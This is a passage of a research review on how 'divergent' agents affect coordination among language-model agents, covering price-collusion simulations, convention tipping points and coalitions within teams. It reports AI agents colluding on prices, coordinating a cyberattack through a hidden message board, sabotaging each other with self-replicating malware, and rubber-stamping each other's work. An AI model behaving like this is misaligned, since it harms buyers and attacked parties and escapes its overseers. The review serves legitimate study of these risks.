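Garra's test of a random entrant is the only one in which a planted seller pushed language models below the competitive price. The entrant drew its price at random between 1.43 and 1.52. In seven runs with the profit-first instructions, the two language models charged 1.33 on average, compared with 1.73 without the entrant. Their competitive price with the entrant in the market was 1.39, so they were charging less than was profitable. Garra notes that this may reflect excessive pressure rather than a return to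 normal competition.

Garra didn't compare the random entrant with an ordinary third language model, so the entrant's unusual rule may not have caused the drop. In Keppo's market with three patient agents, an ordinary third seller raised the price to 2.00, which suggests that the rule could matter. But those agents used a different model and different prompts. Separating the effect of the rule from that of an extra seller would require testing both kinds of entrant in the same market.

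## Simulated markets that mix models from different developers

If sellers buy their pricing agents from different developers, the market contains a mix of models without anyone adding a deliberately divergent agent. Idowu and colleagues recommend this variety as a safeguard. In simulations so far, it hasn't reliably reduced collusion, because the outcome depends on which models are combined. In the most detailed experiment, one pair of models colluded more successfully than either did with copies of itself, while a mix of four brought prices close to the competitive level.

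### Four models in eleven markets

In Lee's four-seller market, the competitive price is 1.33 and the monopoly price is 2.05. He ran it with four inexpensive models: Google's Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5, OpenAI's GPT-5 nano and DeepSeek's Flash model. He set each model's reasoning to the lowest level its developer allows. Every seller received the same instruction to maximise its long-run profit. Each also received its marginal cost, the last 20 rounds and its own short notes, but not the demand rule. The sellers couldn't send each other messages.

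Four of the markets had four copies of one model. Six had two copies of one model and two of another, and one had a single copy of each of the four models. Lee ran each market 20 times, with 200 rounds per run, and measured the last 50 rounds of each run.

All the sellers had the same objective, so the experiment shows the effect of mixing models with different habits, but not different goals. It also did not include a market in which one model faced three copies of another, which would be the closest equivalent to planting a single divergent agent.

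The table includes an index of consumer surplus, which is what buyers gain from paying less than they were willing to pay. The index is 0 at the monopoly price and 1 at the competitive price, so a negative figure means buyers were worse off than they would have been under a perfect cartel. A run counts as settled if sellers changed their prices in no more than five of the last 50 rounds.

| Models in the market | Average price | Collusion index | Consumer-surplus index | Settled runs (of 20) |
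|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude only | 1.91 | 0.79 | 0.21 | 19 |
| Gemini only | 2.29 | 0.72 | −0.19 | 19 |
| DeepSeek only | 1.51 | 0.24 | 0.76 | 14 |
| GPT only | 2.62 | −0.15 | −0.11 | 0 |
| Gemini and Claude | 2.08 | 0.92 | −0.01 | 20 |
| Gemini and DeepSeek | 1.82 | 0.73 | 0.32 | 14 |
| Claude and DeepSeek | 1.56 | 0.33 | 0.69 | 16 |
| Gemini and GPT | 2.06 | 0.35 | 0.15 | 1 |
| Claude and GPT | 1.55 | −0.04 | 0.85 | 3 |
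| GPT and DeepSeek | 1.55 | −0.11 | 0.91 | 2 |
| All four | 1.41 | 0.02 | 0.94 | 5 |

The uniform markets differ so much that Lee calls collusion a property of the model. *Faithful yet Collusive* (2026) also found that pricing differed by model. Three proprietary models charged more than the competitive price in markets with two sellers and with three, while some smaller open-source models undercut each other destructively.

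### What mixing did to profits and prices

Mixing models had no clear effect on the collusion index overall. The mixed markets averaged 0.31 and the uniform ones 0.40, a difference that could easily be due to chance. But the index also falls when sellers charge more than the monopoly price, as the GPT sellers did, so it doesn't always reflect a benefit to buyers.

Prices suggest that mixing models had an effect. Averaging the table's rows gives a price of 2.08 for markets with one model, 1.77 for markets with two and 1.41 for the market with all four. The consumer-surplus index rises from 0.17 to 0.49 to 0.94. Each model makes up a quarter of the sellers in all three groups, so the pattern can't be due to one group having more of the collusive models. Lee tested the difference between mixed and uniform markets only for the collusion index.

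However, most of the benefit depends on the markets that contain GPT. Without them, the average price falls only from 1.90 with one model to 1.82 with two, while the collusion index rises from 0.58 to 0.66. GPT sellers drifted to very high prices when they competed only with copies of themselves, but not when half the sellers were Claude or DeepSeek. Some of the low averages also come from runs in which prices fell below cost, which real firms couldn't sustain for long.

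The pairing of Gemini and Claude had the highest collusion index, at 0.92, but buyers paid about the same on average as in the two uniform markets, 2.08 compared with 2.10. In their own uniform market, Gemini sellers sometimes charged far more than was profitable, while Claude sellers in theirs usually charged somewhat less than the monopoly price. The mixed market's average was almost exactly the price a cartel would choose, so the sellers gained.

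In the market with all four models, 10 of the 20 runs ended close to competitive profit, seven showed partial collusion and three ended near the monopoly level. Lee compared seven mixed markets with their uniform counterparts, and making more comparisons raises the odds that one will look significant by chance. After correction for this, the improvement in the index from 0.40 to 0.02 is no longer significant on his main test (p = 0.117), although it narrowly remains so on a secondary one (p = 0.049). The difference was almost the same in both batches of ten runs, which makes a chance result somewhat less likely.

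It is less clear that the improvement would have lasted. The index in the market with all four models averaged 0.15 over the last 100 rounds, so it must have averaged about 0.28 in the first 50 of those rounds and 0.02 in the last 50. Only five of the 20 runs had settled. Longer runs might have ended with more competition or with another rise in prices.

### How prices come to rest

The models' opening prices and their behaviour in the first 30 rounds explain much of the difference between markets. Gemini sellers opened at 3.00 in every run and Claude sellers at 2.50. DeepSeek sellers opened at 2.74 on average and GPT sellers at 1.87. Most sellers started above the monopoly price and gradually lowered their prices.

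During this descent, when a rival newly undercut them, DeepSeek sellers cut their own price in the next round 63 percent of the time, Claude sellers 54 percent and Gemini sellers 51 percent. After round 30, those figures dropped to 31, 18 and 22 percent. Gemini and Claude sellers then changed their prices for any reason in fewer than one round in ten, so market prices stayed roughly at the level they had fallen to.

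Prices in markets that included Gemini started higher and usually settled higher. When two Gemini sellers replaced half the sellers in a DeepSeek market, the average price rose from 1.51 to 1.82. Claude started with lower prices, and DeepSeek's frequent cuts pulled them down further before Claude stopped responding, which left the Claude and DeepSeek market at 1.56.

Unlike Calvano's Q-learning agents, which punished price cuts, Lee's sellers mostly did not punish late cuts. A seller could therefore have cut its price and won customers without starting a price war, so something other than the threat of punishment must have kept the price up. The sellers may have stopped looking for a better price.

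Timing may then matter more for a planted agent than the ability to withstand punishment. An agent that charges a low price from the first round could pull the others' prices down while they are still responding, but they may ignore one that arrives after they have stopped. Buyers would then benefit mainly by switching to the planted agent, so it would need a lot of capacity. This is an inference from how the sellers treated one another. Lee counted any undercut of at least one cent and didn't test how settled sellers respond to a much larger cut or to a newcomer.

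### Markets that never settle

GPT sellers kept almost every market they were in from settling. Only 11 of the 100 runs with GPT sellers settled, compared with 102 of the 120 runs without them. The all-Gemini market settled in 19 of 20 runs, but replacing two of its four sellers with GPT reduced that to one.

The GPT sellers' notes contained no profit calculations, only a rule to stay near rivals' prices and adjust if the gap became too large. In many rounds, these sellers moved their prices slightly towards their rivals'. According to Lee, the other model treated each move as a signal and responded, which gave GPT a new price to follow, and the cycle repeated. Notes don't reliably show why a model chose a price, but the price records fit this account.

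Planting a seller that never settles on a price, as a regulator might do to break up collusion, would not necessarily lower prices. In the 20 runs with GPT alone, the price drifted to between 2.80 and 3.20 in 14 runs and fell below cost in two. On average, both buyers and sellers were worse off than under a cartel.

Results with other models varied just as much. The market that combined Claude and GPT had an average price of 1.55, much lower than the 1.91 in the market with only Claude. The market that combined Gemini and GPT averaged 2.06, about the monopoly price, and its collusion index was 0.05 in the first batch of ten runs and 0.65 in the second. A regulator that uses an agent to unsettle a market has little control over where prices go.

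### Who collects the profit

In two-model markets, DeepSeek earned more than Claude, Claude more than Gemini, and all three more than GPT. Gemini, which did the most to raise the price, therefore earned the least of the three models that settled. When Gemini and DeepSeek shared a market, Gemini sellers charged 1.85 on average and DeepSeek sellers 1.79. By Lee's profit index, that works out to about 0.15 a round for each Gemini seller and 0.19 for each DeepSeek seller.

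A seller that charges slightly less than its rivals wins more customers. This advantage seems to have lasted for 150 rounds because Gemini sellers rarely responded to an undercut once they had settled on a price. But Gemini and Claude earned the same in 14 of their 20 shared runs, usually because both had stopped at the same price, and Claude earned more in the other six. Lee writes that the same ranking appeared when all four models competed, but Claude was slightly ahead of DeepSeek in that setting.

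Bichler and colleagues also found that in markets where agents differed in how they received information and chose prices, one agent can keep the price high while another sells just below it. So a leader and a follower can emerge even without a mix of models from different developers.

GPT's poor profits make it an unlikely safeguard in practice. In its market with DeepSeek, a GPT seller earned roughly 0.02 a round while a DeepSeek seller earned 0.11. GPT's price drifted, so it was above its partner's when the partner had just cut its price and below when the partner had just raised it. A firm that noticed the low profits would have good reason to switch models, which would remove the instability GPT caused.

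A profitable follower like DeepSeek has a better chance of staying in the market, but it doesn't necessarily lower the price much. The price still averaged 1.82 when Gemini and DeepSeek were paired. Lee points out that liability rules would also be hard to apply to such a pair, because the firm whose agent raised the price isn't the one that profited most.

### Auctions and vending machines

Agrawal, Teo and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating LLM Agent Collusion in Double Auctions*, tested a market in which buyers and sellers both name prices. Five sellers each had metal that cost them $80 per lot, and five buyers valued each lot at $100. In each of 30 rounds, the auction matched the highest bids with the lowest asking prices and set the price of each trade halfway between the two. The researchers took $90 as the competitive price. Sellers could message each other, so they could collude explicitly.

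The sellers were copies of OpenAI's GPT-4.1, copies of Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, or three GPT sellers with two Claude sellers.

| Sellers | Average trade price | Sellers' total profit |
|---|---|---|
| GPT only | $91.44 | $603 |
| Three GPT, two Claude | $89.37 | $638 |
| Claude only | $88.63 | $536 |

The mixed group made the most profit, which is one reason Agrawal and colleagues conclude that mixed groups aren't always less prone to collusion. But its higher profit seems to have come from selling more, since its average price was slightly below the competitive level. Dividing each group's total profit by its average profit per lot suggests about 53 sales for the GPT sellers, 68 for the mixed group and 62 for the Claude sellers. Buyers therefore probably gained more in total from the mixed group than from the GPT sellers. The margins of error for profit overlap widely, so the ranking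 of the three groups is uncertain.

Agrawal and colleagues found that Claude sellers were more willing to compromise with buyers, which may have pulled down the mixed group's price. As in Lee's experiment, the effect of adding a second developer's model depends on how that model tends to behave. No mixed group in either study had a higher average price than the more expensive of the two uniform groups whose models it combined. Adding a model may therefore help buyers if it prices lower than the existing sellers, and hurt them if it prices higher.

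More capable models have competed in simulations by Andon Labs, a company that tests AI agents by having them run businesses. Several models operate vending machines at the same location for a simulated year and can email one another. Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* (2026) describes five games between Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and Claude Opus 4.8 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5. Only Fable 5 proposed fixing prices. Opus 4.8 accepted its proposals, but GPT-5.5 never did. Fable 5 finished with the least money.

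Models from three developers have colluded in some simulated vending games but not in others. Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and the Chinese model Kimi K3 coordinated their prices, according to Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026), although GPT-5.6 Sol soon sold below the minimum price it had suggested. The three models in Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026) didn't collude in any of the four games it covers.

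GPT-5.5 behaved much like a maverick without anyone giving it a different objective. But its refusal to join an agreement doesn't show that prices were competitive, and the accounts don't compare these markets with ones where every agent runs the same model. The accounts also concern open proposals by email. A model might reject those because it recognises them as illegal, and could still settle on a high price without communicating.

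### Do shared models make coordination easier?

To collude without communicating, sellers have to arrive at a common price and guess how the others will respond to a price cut. Both should be easier if the others run the same model, so Lee expected mixed markets to be less collusive and less stable. The evidence only partly supports this argument.

Four copies of Gemini found a common price immediately because each opened at 3.00. In four of the 20 runs, the market also settled at that price. Each seller then earned about 0.03 a round, less than half the competitive profit, while describing the situation in its notes as a stable cooperative equilibrium. With two Claude sellers in the market, only one run in 20 ended far above the monopoly price. Sharing a model made it easier for the sellers to agree, but it also led them to a price that was bad for everyone.

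As long as GPT wasn't involved, mixed models settled about as often as identical ones, in 50 of 60 runs compared with 52 of 60. According to Lee, *Institutional AI* (2026) also found broadly similar levels of collusion in two-seller markets whether the models came from one developer or two. Keppo and colleagues found that pairing a large model with a smaller one had almost no effect on price.

One reason may be that models from different developers aren't very different. *Strategic Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) distinguishes the similarity agents show by default from the similarity they adopt strategically. It also cites research in which language models evaluated CVs more similarly to one another than human-resources professionals did. Buying models from several developers might reduce the default similarity, but it wouldn't remove the incentive to match a rival's high price.

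Reasoning may make models more alike in how they compete. *Rule-Based Pricing Algorithms and Market Outcomes* (Hillenbrand, Normann and colleagues, 2026) tested language models that each designed a complete pricing rule before a 50-round contest between two sellers, instead of choosing a price every round. The rule included an opening price and instructions for what to do after winning or losing a sale. Prices ran from 2 to 10, and the cheaper seller won the only buyer. The models were Meta's Llama 3.3, Alibaba's Qwen 3.5 and Zhipu's GLM-5, with the last two tested both with and without extended reasoning.

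Across all pairings of these five versions, the average price was 3.55, not significantly different from the average people reached with the same tools. When both sellers used extended reasoning, the average was 5.20. Reasoning models often chose a high opening price and a tit-for-tat rule. Two such rules can keep prices high together even if models from different developers wrote them. The experiment doesn't isolate the effect of mixing developers, since each average includes pairs of identical models. But Lee kept reasoning to a minimum, so his models may have differed more in their behavior than the models firms would use for important pricing decisions.

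Sellers that run on different models may still adjust to one another. *Sticky Collusion* (Cahyono, 2026) studied pairs of agents that were supposed to check each other's work but had learned to approve it unchecked. When one agent was replaced, collusion re-formed as long as it was still rewarded, even if the replacement was a different model.

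## Divergent agents where the coordination is not about prices

AI agents can also coordinate harmfully when no prices are involved. In August 2026, OpenAI researchers described how some of the company's agents, which were supposed to work independently on cybersecurity tests, had used a hidden message board to coordinate an attack on the company Hugging Face. One agent reasoned that it should continue because its peers were doing the same. Anderson (2026), in *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents*, knew of no evidence that any agent had tried to report or stop the attack, so the case can't show what a dissenter might have achieved.

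In controlled experiments, a committed minority can overturn a population's shared habit. The population then usually adopts the minority's habit, so its members remain coordinated. Uncooperative agents can also ruin cooperation that people want.

### How a population settles on a convention

A convention is a practice that people follow mainly because others do, such as shaking hands. Researchers often study conventions with the naming game, in which players try to pick the same name as their partner. In *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations*, Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2024) had language models play this game, using Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and three versions of Meta's Llama, all now several generations old.

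In each meeting, two randomly chosen agents each picked a letter from a list without seeing the other's choice. Both gained 100 points if the letters matched and lost 50 if they didn't. Each agent saw a record of its own last five meetings, and the instructions didn't mention a wider group.

Groups of 24 agents choosing among ten letters each settled on a single letter, within about 15 rounds for every model except Llama 2. Groups of 200 also reached agreement. In a two-letter version, Llama 3.1 agents almost always repeated a letter that had just worked and switched after a failure, so a letter that matched a few times early on by chance could spread through the group.

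Some letters became the convention more often than others. When the only choices were Q and M, agents with no history picked each about equally often, but M became the convention in all 40 runs with Llama 3 and with Llama 3.1, in 36 with Llama 2 and in 26 with Claude. This preference emerged from the interactions, so testing a single agent wouldn't have revealed it.

### How large a committed minority has to be

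Ashery and colleagues then started with groups in which every agent remembered only one of the two letters, and added committed agents that always used the other. The table shows how many committed agents it took to convert the whole group.

| Model | Group size | Committed agents needed to replace M with Q | Committed agents needed to replace Q with M |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 | 48 | 6 (13%) | 1 (2%) |
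| Llama 3.1 | 24 | 10 (42%) | 0 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 24 | 5 (21%) | 5 (21%) |
| Llama 2 | 24 | 16 (67%) | 11 (46%) |

A committed minority can win because each agent sees only a handful of meetings. If 20 percent of agents always use Q and everyone else uses M, an agent that knew this would stick with M, because M matches in about 80 percent of meetings. But suppose ordinary agents use whichever letter they met more often in their last five meetings. About 6 percent of them will by chance have met Q at least three times. When they switch, Q's overall share rises to about 25 percent, so more agents meet it often enough to switch. By the eighth repetition of this step, Q has passed 50 percent.

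With only 10 percent committed, fewer than 1 percent of ordinary agents meet Q that often, and Q's share stops rising at about 11 percent. Under this simple rule, the tipping point in a large group is around 17 percent. Real language models follow more complicated rules and may favour one letter, which helps explain why the figures in the table vary so much. Llama 3.1 groups abandoned Q without any committed agents.

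Human groups seem to tip at a threshold close to Claude's. A 2018 experiment by Centola and co-authors, which Ashery and colleagues cite, supports a figure of about 25 percent. Estimates from theoretical models range from 10 to 40 percent, and some studies of real social and linguistic change suggest that minorities as small as 0.3 percent can be enough. A designer therefore can't assume that a quarter of the population will be either sufficient or necessary.

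The figures for language models are also rough. Ashery and colleagues ran each test ten times, or three times for Llama 3, and for most models they gave the minority only 30 rounds to succeed. A smaller minority might have won with more time. All the thresholds were measured with one pair of letters, and every group consisted of copies of one model.

Critics have suggested that the models may have learned the game from their training data, and that repeating a successful name is trivial for an agent. *Reply to "Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage"* (2025) answers that these criticisms overlook the results for whole groups, including the tipping points. The objection about training data still matters for planted agents, because models that recognise a well-known game could behave differently in an unfamiliar task.

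### One convention replaces another

Ashery and colleagues counted a convention as overturned only when agents matched in at least 95 percent of recent meetings, so they were coordinating almost perfectly again after the change.

Getting agents to agree on something different works if the harm comes from what they agree on. If four sellers moved from a price of 2.05 to 1.33, they would still all charge the same price, but buyers would be much better off. But if agents are hiding messages from their overseers, getting them to switch to a different code doesn't help, because the messages would still be hidden.

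A minority below the tipping point makes the convention work less well but doesn't replace it. If 10 percent of agents always use a new letter and the rest keep the old one, about 18 percent of meetings pair an agent from each side and fail, for as long as the minority stays. Someone who wants to disrupt coordination without establishing a new convention might therefore do better with a minority too small to reach the tipping point.

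A committed minority may find it harder to change a coordinated price than a naming convention. In the naming game, players earn the same reward whether everybody uses M or everybody uses Q, so a group loses nothing by switching. Sellers in Lee's market would lose more than half their profit by moving from the monopoly price to the competitive one. One committed seller makes up 25 percent of that four-seller market, the share at which groups switched conventions in Centola's experiment, but the other three still gain by coordinating.

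### Agents that do the opposite of the majority

A divergent agent could also aim for disorder by moving away from whatever the majority does. Hong and Strogatz analysed a mathematical version of this idea in *Conformists and contrarians in a Kuramoto model with identical natural frequencies* (2011). Their model describes oscillators, which are things that repeat a cycle, such as fireflies that flash at regular intervals.

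It may help to picture runners on a circular track who all have the same natural speed. Conformists speed up or slow down to get closer to the group's average position, while contrarians try to reach the opposite side of the track. A runner's position θ changes at the rate

speed = ω + K × R × sin(Φ − θ)

Here ω is the natural speed and Φ is the group's average position. R measures how bunched the runners are, from 0 if their positions cancel out to 1 if they are all at the same point. K is positive for conformists and negative for contrarians, and its size measures how strongly a runner reacts.

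Suppose the runners start out scattered around the track. According to the equation, a small bunch grows only if

share of conformists × their strength > share of contrarians × their strength

If contrarians react as strongly as the other agents, they must make up more than half of the group to keep it scattered. If they react three times as strongly, just over a quarter is enough.

Breaking up a group that is already in step is harder. Suppose 30 percent of the runners are contrarians who react three times as strongly as the conformists. A group that starts scattered stays scattered, but if the conformists are already running together, the contrarians gather on the opposite side of the track and the two factions stay opposite each other. R is then 0.70 − 0.30 = 0.40, which looks like a large fall from 1, although the conformists are still perfectly in step. At this strength, contrarians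 can't reliably break up the conformists unless they make up at least half of the group.

The runners may also keep drifting from where their natural speed would put them. *Phase holonomy underlies puzzling temporal patterns in Kuramoto models with two sub-populations* (2024) reports a simulation of 500 oscillators, half of them conformists with a strength of 0.7 and half contrarians with a strength of 0.3. The group developed a travelling wave, in which the conformists in effect chased the contrarians around the track.

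These results assume that every oscillator reacts to the whole group. In networks where each oscillator reacts only to its neighbours, contrarians can even strengthen synchrony, as the title of *Contrariety and Inhibition enhance synchronization in a small-world network of phase oscillators* (2019) indicates. *An efficient approach to suppress the negative role of contrarian oscillators* (2017) proposes a tit-for-tat rule that the other oscillators can use against contrarians. Language models aren't oscillators, so the exact thresholds don't apply to them. But the oscillator model gives a reason to test separately whether a divergent agent can prevent coordination and whether it can end coordination that already exists.

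### Random behaviour that helps a group coordinate

An agent that sometimes acts at random can help a group coordinate rather than disrupt it. In 2017, Shirado and Christakis published an experiment with 4,000 people in networks of 20 players. Each player chose a colour, and the group succeeded only when no two neighbours had the same one. In some networks, bots took three of the 20 places. When the bots held central positions and made a small share of their choices at random, the median time to a solution fell by 55.6 percent.

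The noise helped because groups can get stuck. Every player may have chosen the best colour given their neighbours' colours, while a few clashes remain in the network. Nobody then has a reason to change colour, even though the group could solve the problem if someone did. A bot's random change can look like a mistake to its neighbours but still lead them to a solution.

Sellers can also get stuck. In four of Lee's runs, four copies of Gemini stayed at a price of 3.00, where each earned less than under competition. A seller that occasionally tried other prices might have helped them find the monopoly price. That would have been better for everyone, but still far from competitive. Garra's random entrant did lower prices, but it charged only low ones, which may have mattered more than the randomness.

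Bots can also strengthen cooperation by changing who interacts with whom. In *Network Engineering Using Autonomous Agents Increases Cooperation in Human Groups* (Shirado and Christakis, 2020), 1,024 people played a game in which each could contribute to a common benefit. When bots intervened in people's choice of partners, the cooperation rate rose from 60.4 to 79.4 percent. Idowu and colleagues recommend regular reshuffling to disrupt collusion, but this experiment suggests that its effect depends on who ends up with whom.

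### When people want the agents to cooperate

The same behaviour that undermines a cartel can destroy a shared resource. Suppose five agents fish in a lake that holds 100 tonnes of fish, and whatever they leave each month doubles, up to a limit of 100 tonnes. If each catches 10 tonnes, the stock falls to 50 and recovers fully, so they can continue indefinitely. If one catches 30 tonnes and the others keep to 10, the stock falls to 30 and recovers only to 60. The next month, they empty the lake because they try to catch 70 tonnes again and only 60 are left.

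*The Subtle Art of Defection* (Kulshreshtha et al., 2026) simulated groups of language-model agents that managed shared resources. Groups of cooperative agents survived all 12 rounds without overusing the resource. When the researchers introduced uncooperative behaviour, groups could collapse within one to seven rounds.

The members of a cartel or a fishery all gain if each limits how much it sells or catches. An agent that refuses may lower prices for buyers in the cartel's market, but it may leave everyone without fish in the fishery. Its designer therefore has to know whether the group's restraint helps or harms outsiders, and an agent that moves between tasks would have to recognise the difference.

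Uncooperative players can also influence the people around them. In *Cooperation and Contagion in Web-Based, Networked Public Goods Experiments*, Suri and Watts (2011) planted artificial players in groups of 24 that contributed either everything or nothing. People's contributions generally rose and fell with their neighbours'. A planted agent that contributes nothing can thus reduce the group's total by more than the amount it withholds.

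Agents with different goals can end up in open conflict. In an experiment from Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026), agents working on the same software had incompatible instructions about which programming language to convert it to. According to Anderson, they tried to shut one another down and escalated to sabotage with self-replicating malware, though nobody had asked them to fight. A planted agent with a conflicting goal would need firm limits on what it may do to achieve that goal.

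Some disagreement is useful, however. *Notes on patterns and problems in emerging multiagent* summarises another Anthropic experiment, in which each agent held a different piece of evidence for the correct decision, while the information they all shared pointed to a wrong one. The group could succeed only if agents raised their own evidence and argued against the consensus. More capable models did better. The dissenters had different information but the same goal as everyone else, so they could disagree without working against the group.

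Dishonest dissenters are more dangerous. *When collaboration fails* (Kraidia, Qaddara and colleagues, 2026) points out that teams of language models that debate a question can outperform a single model, but this advantage depends on all of them being honest. A persuasive agent planted to break up a harmful consensus could therefore also talk a team out of a correct answer.

The damage a divergent agent does also depends on its role. *Objective Misalignment in LLM-based Multi Agent Social Deception Game* changed some agents' objectives in Werewolf, a game in which players try to work out who secretly belongs to the opposing team. Agents whose objectives differed from their team's often achieved their own objectives, especially in powerful roles.

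### Measuring a coalition inside a team

*COLOSSEUM* (Nakamura, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) presents a way to measure how much a harmful coalition takes from the rest of a cooperative team. The agents share out software tasks, schedule meetings, or move patients and supplies between hospitals. They are supposed to maximise the team's total score, but two or more of them may secretly pursue a different goal.

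The method calculates each agent's regret, which is the difference between its score and the best score it could have achieved by changing only its own choice. If two coalition members have regrets of 1 and 3, and two other agents have regrets of 4 and 6, the averages are 2 and 5, so the coalition's advantage is 3. Nakamura and colleagues separately measure how far the team's total falls short of the best possible result, since a coalition can benefit itself without reducing the team's total much. A language model also reads the agents' messages and rates them for collusion from 0 to 5.

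In tests of 19 models, giving two agents a private channel without any instruction to collude raised this rating by 0.51 on average. The coalition's advantage rose by 0.31, too small and uncertain a change to distinguish from zero. Most models talked more like colluders without reliably gaining from it, so an overseer that reads only the messages could overestimate the harm. The private channel also gave the pair more room to communicate, and the test can't separate the effect of that extra room from the effect of secrecy.

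In the hospital tests, overall regret, where 0 is the best possible result, was between 0.04 and 0.09 in normal operation. It rose to between 0.16 and 0.30 when a coalition that included the agent distributing supplies tried to lower the team's score regardless of the consequences. Coalitions of only ordinary departments generally did less damage, and with the model Kimi K2, regret stayed at 0.07. A planted agent could therefore be most effective at disrupting coordination, but also most dangerous, when it controls a shared resource.

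When several agents in a scheduling task repeated a false claim that a colleague was unavailable all week, the other agents' belief in it rose roughly in proportion to the number repeating it, with no obvious tipping point. In the naming game, by contrast, a minority's influence grows sharply once it reaches a critical size. The difference may arise because an agent in the scheduling task doesn't have to match its neighbours' beliefs to do well. The false claim affected the team's schedule less than it affected the agents' beliefs.

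Nakamura and colleagues tested two remedies. The first was a monitor that read the private channel and posted suspicious messages where the whole team could see them. This reduced the average advantage of coalitions told to collude from 3.80 to 0.42 over 40 paired runs, although the size of the reduction is uncertain. The second let agents check claims about a colleague's availability against a reliable record. The share that accepted a false claim fell from 8 in 40 to none.

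Neither remedy adds a dissenting agent to the coalition. The monitor has a different objective from the colluders, but it doesn't do any of the team's tasks, so it is closer to the shadow agents that Idowu and colleagues describe. Researchers could use the same measurements to test whether a dissenter weakens the coalition and whether it makes the team's work worse.

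## How other agents absorb, exploit or adapt to a divergent agent

A divergent agent that lowers prices when it arrives may lose that effect once the other sellers respond. A rival can steer it, the other sellers can learn to coordinate again, and its owner can quietly change it. In simulations, trained pricing agents mostly stop colluding when they meet an unfamiliar partner, whatever that partner charges, but much of the collusion returns if they keep learning. Of the possible defences, rotating partners has the most direct experimental support, while random timing is so far mainly a proposal.

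### Steering an agent whose learning rule is known

A rival that knows how an agent learns can act now to influence what the agent does later. In *Strategizing against No-regret Learners*, Deng, Schneider and Sivan (2019) worked out when this benefits the rival. They studied a mean-based learner, which nearly always picks the action with the best record so far, as many common no-regret algorithms do.

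The table is a version of their example. The rival chooses a row and the learner a column. Each cell gives the rival's payoff first and the learner's second.

| | Left | Middle | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top | 0, 0.1 | −2, −1 | −2, 0 |
| Bottom | 0, −1 | −2, 1 | 2, 0 |

The rival would like to play Bottom while the learner plays Right, but if it announced that it would always play Bottom, the learner would choose Middle. Announcing a random mix of the two rows doesn't help. If the rival plays Bottom more than half the time, the learner still chooses Middle. If it plays Bottom half the time or less, its average payoff when the learner plays Right is zero or negative. The most the rival can get from an announced strategy is therefore 0.

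The rival can do better by changing its behaviour halfway through. In a 100-round game, suppose it plays Top for the first 50 rounds. The learner's record then shows 5 points for Left, 0 for Right and −50 for Middle. The rival now switches to Bottom. Left loses its lead within five rounds, and the learner moves to Right. Middle would now earn the learner a point every round, but because of its poor record, the learner doesn't choose it before the game ends. The rival collects 2 points in each of the last 45 rounds, an average of 0.9 per round over the whole game.

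The learner ends with 0 points, and playing any single action in every round would not have earned it more, so it has no regret. But in the 45 rounds when it played Right, Middle would have earned it 45 points. A learner with no swap regret wouldn't have missed out on those points. Deng and colleagues proved that a rival can gain no more from such a learner, or from any no-regret learner with only two actions, than from announcing its strategy in advance. This gives buyers limited protection, because a rival in a two-seller market can already keep prices high by committing to the right random prices.

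Keeping the algorithm's details secret may not help much, since the same plan works against every mean-based learner. *The Complexity of Strategizing Against No-Regret Learners* (2026) shows that finding the best plan against a particular learner can be computationally hard, but a rival may be satisfied with a good one. Steering is less dependable with several learners. *Playing against no-regret players* (2022) gives an example in which a rival facing two learners earns less than it could guarantee itself against one.

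Deng's game has no buyers, so it shows that steering can be profitable but not that it raises prices. Pricing simulations come closer to showing that. In *Beyond Human Intervention*, Grondin, Charpentier and Ratz built a newcomer that first watches the market and then learns from up to 4,000 old observations and the 400 most recent ones. If its profit drops, it gives the recent ones more weight. Against a rival with a fixed strategy, it quickly learned to exploit that strategy for its own profit. When its objective also gave weight to the rival's profit, it quickly reached a collusive outcome instead, although the rival never agreed to collude or changed its strategy.

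The researchers also made the rival charge just above the competitive price for a while. The newcomer cut its own price at once, then adjusted it again when the rival went back to its old strategy. A planted agent that charges a low price for a limited time might also affect other agents' prices only temporarily.

Grondin and her co-authors found that a simple Q-learning agent can also earn more by experimenting for longer than its partner, because it is still learning after the partner has settled. A regulator that trains an agent once and then freezes it could therefore make it easy for the other sellers to exploit. They can't steer the price of an agent that always charges 1.33, though they can still coordinate around it.

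### Colluding agents that meet a stranger

The other sellers may also be poorly prepared for a newcomer. Eschenbaum, Mellgren and Zahn (2022), in *Robust Algorithmic Collusion*, trained pairs of Q-learning agents in separate simulations, then paired agents from different simulations without further learning. With their original partners, the agents had an average collusion index between 0.70 and 0.87, depending on costs. With unfamiliar partners they were competitive on average, even when they played for longer. Each agent had learned responses that suited only its original partner.

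Lopes de Moraes and De Losso (2026), in *Algorithmic Collusion Without Deterrence*, ran a similar test with 1,024 pairs and also matched the trained agents with sellers that never changed their price. The index in the table measures prices instead of profits, and in the last two rows it covers only the trained agent's price.

| Partner of the trained agent | Index |
|---|---|
| The agent it trained with | 0.67 |
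| An agent from another simulation | 0.13 |
| A seller that always charges the competitive price | 0.12 |
| A seller that always charges the monopoly price | 0.22 |

An agent trained to collude elsewhere disrupted coordination almost as much as one committed to the competitive price. Even a seller that always charged the monopoly price didn't get the trained agent to charge much more. So when a study plants a low-price agent among frozen Q-learning agents, any disruption may come from the agent being unfamiliar rather than from its low price.

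The same experiments cast doubt on whether these agents punish price cuts. When the researchers forced one agent to raise its price, its partner usually cut its own, much as it did after a price cut, and both then returned to their old prices. In 914 of the 1,024 pairs, every possible combination of past prices led back to the same outcome, after about five rounds on average. If a regulator temporarily took over one of the two sellers, high prices would return soon after the trained program regained control, provided neither program had learned anything in the meantime.

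The agents also missed profitable ways to deviate. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso calculated the best strategy against each agent's partner, with the partner's strategy held fixed, and found that it would have raised profit by 17.5 percent on average. A single price cut followed by a return to the old strategy usually wasn't profitable. A more sophisticated seller that found the better strategy might abandon the arrangement without a subsidy, although the calculation doesn't show what buyers would then pay.

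### What brings the collusion back

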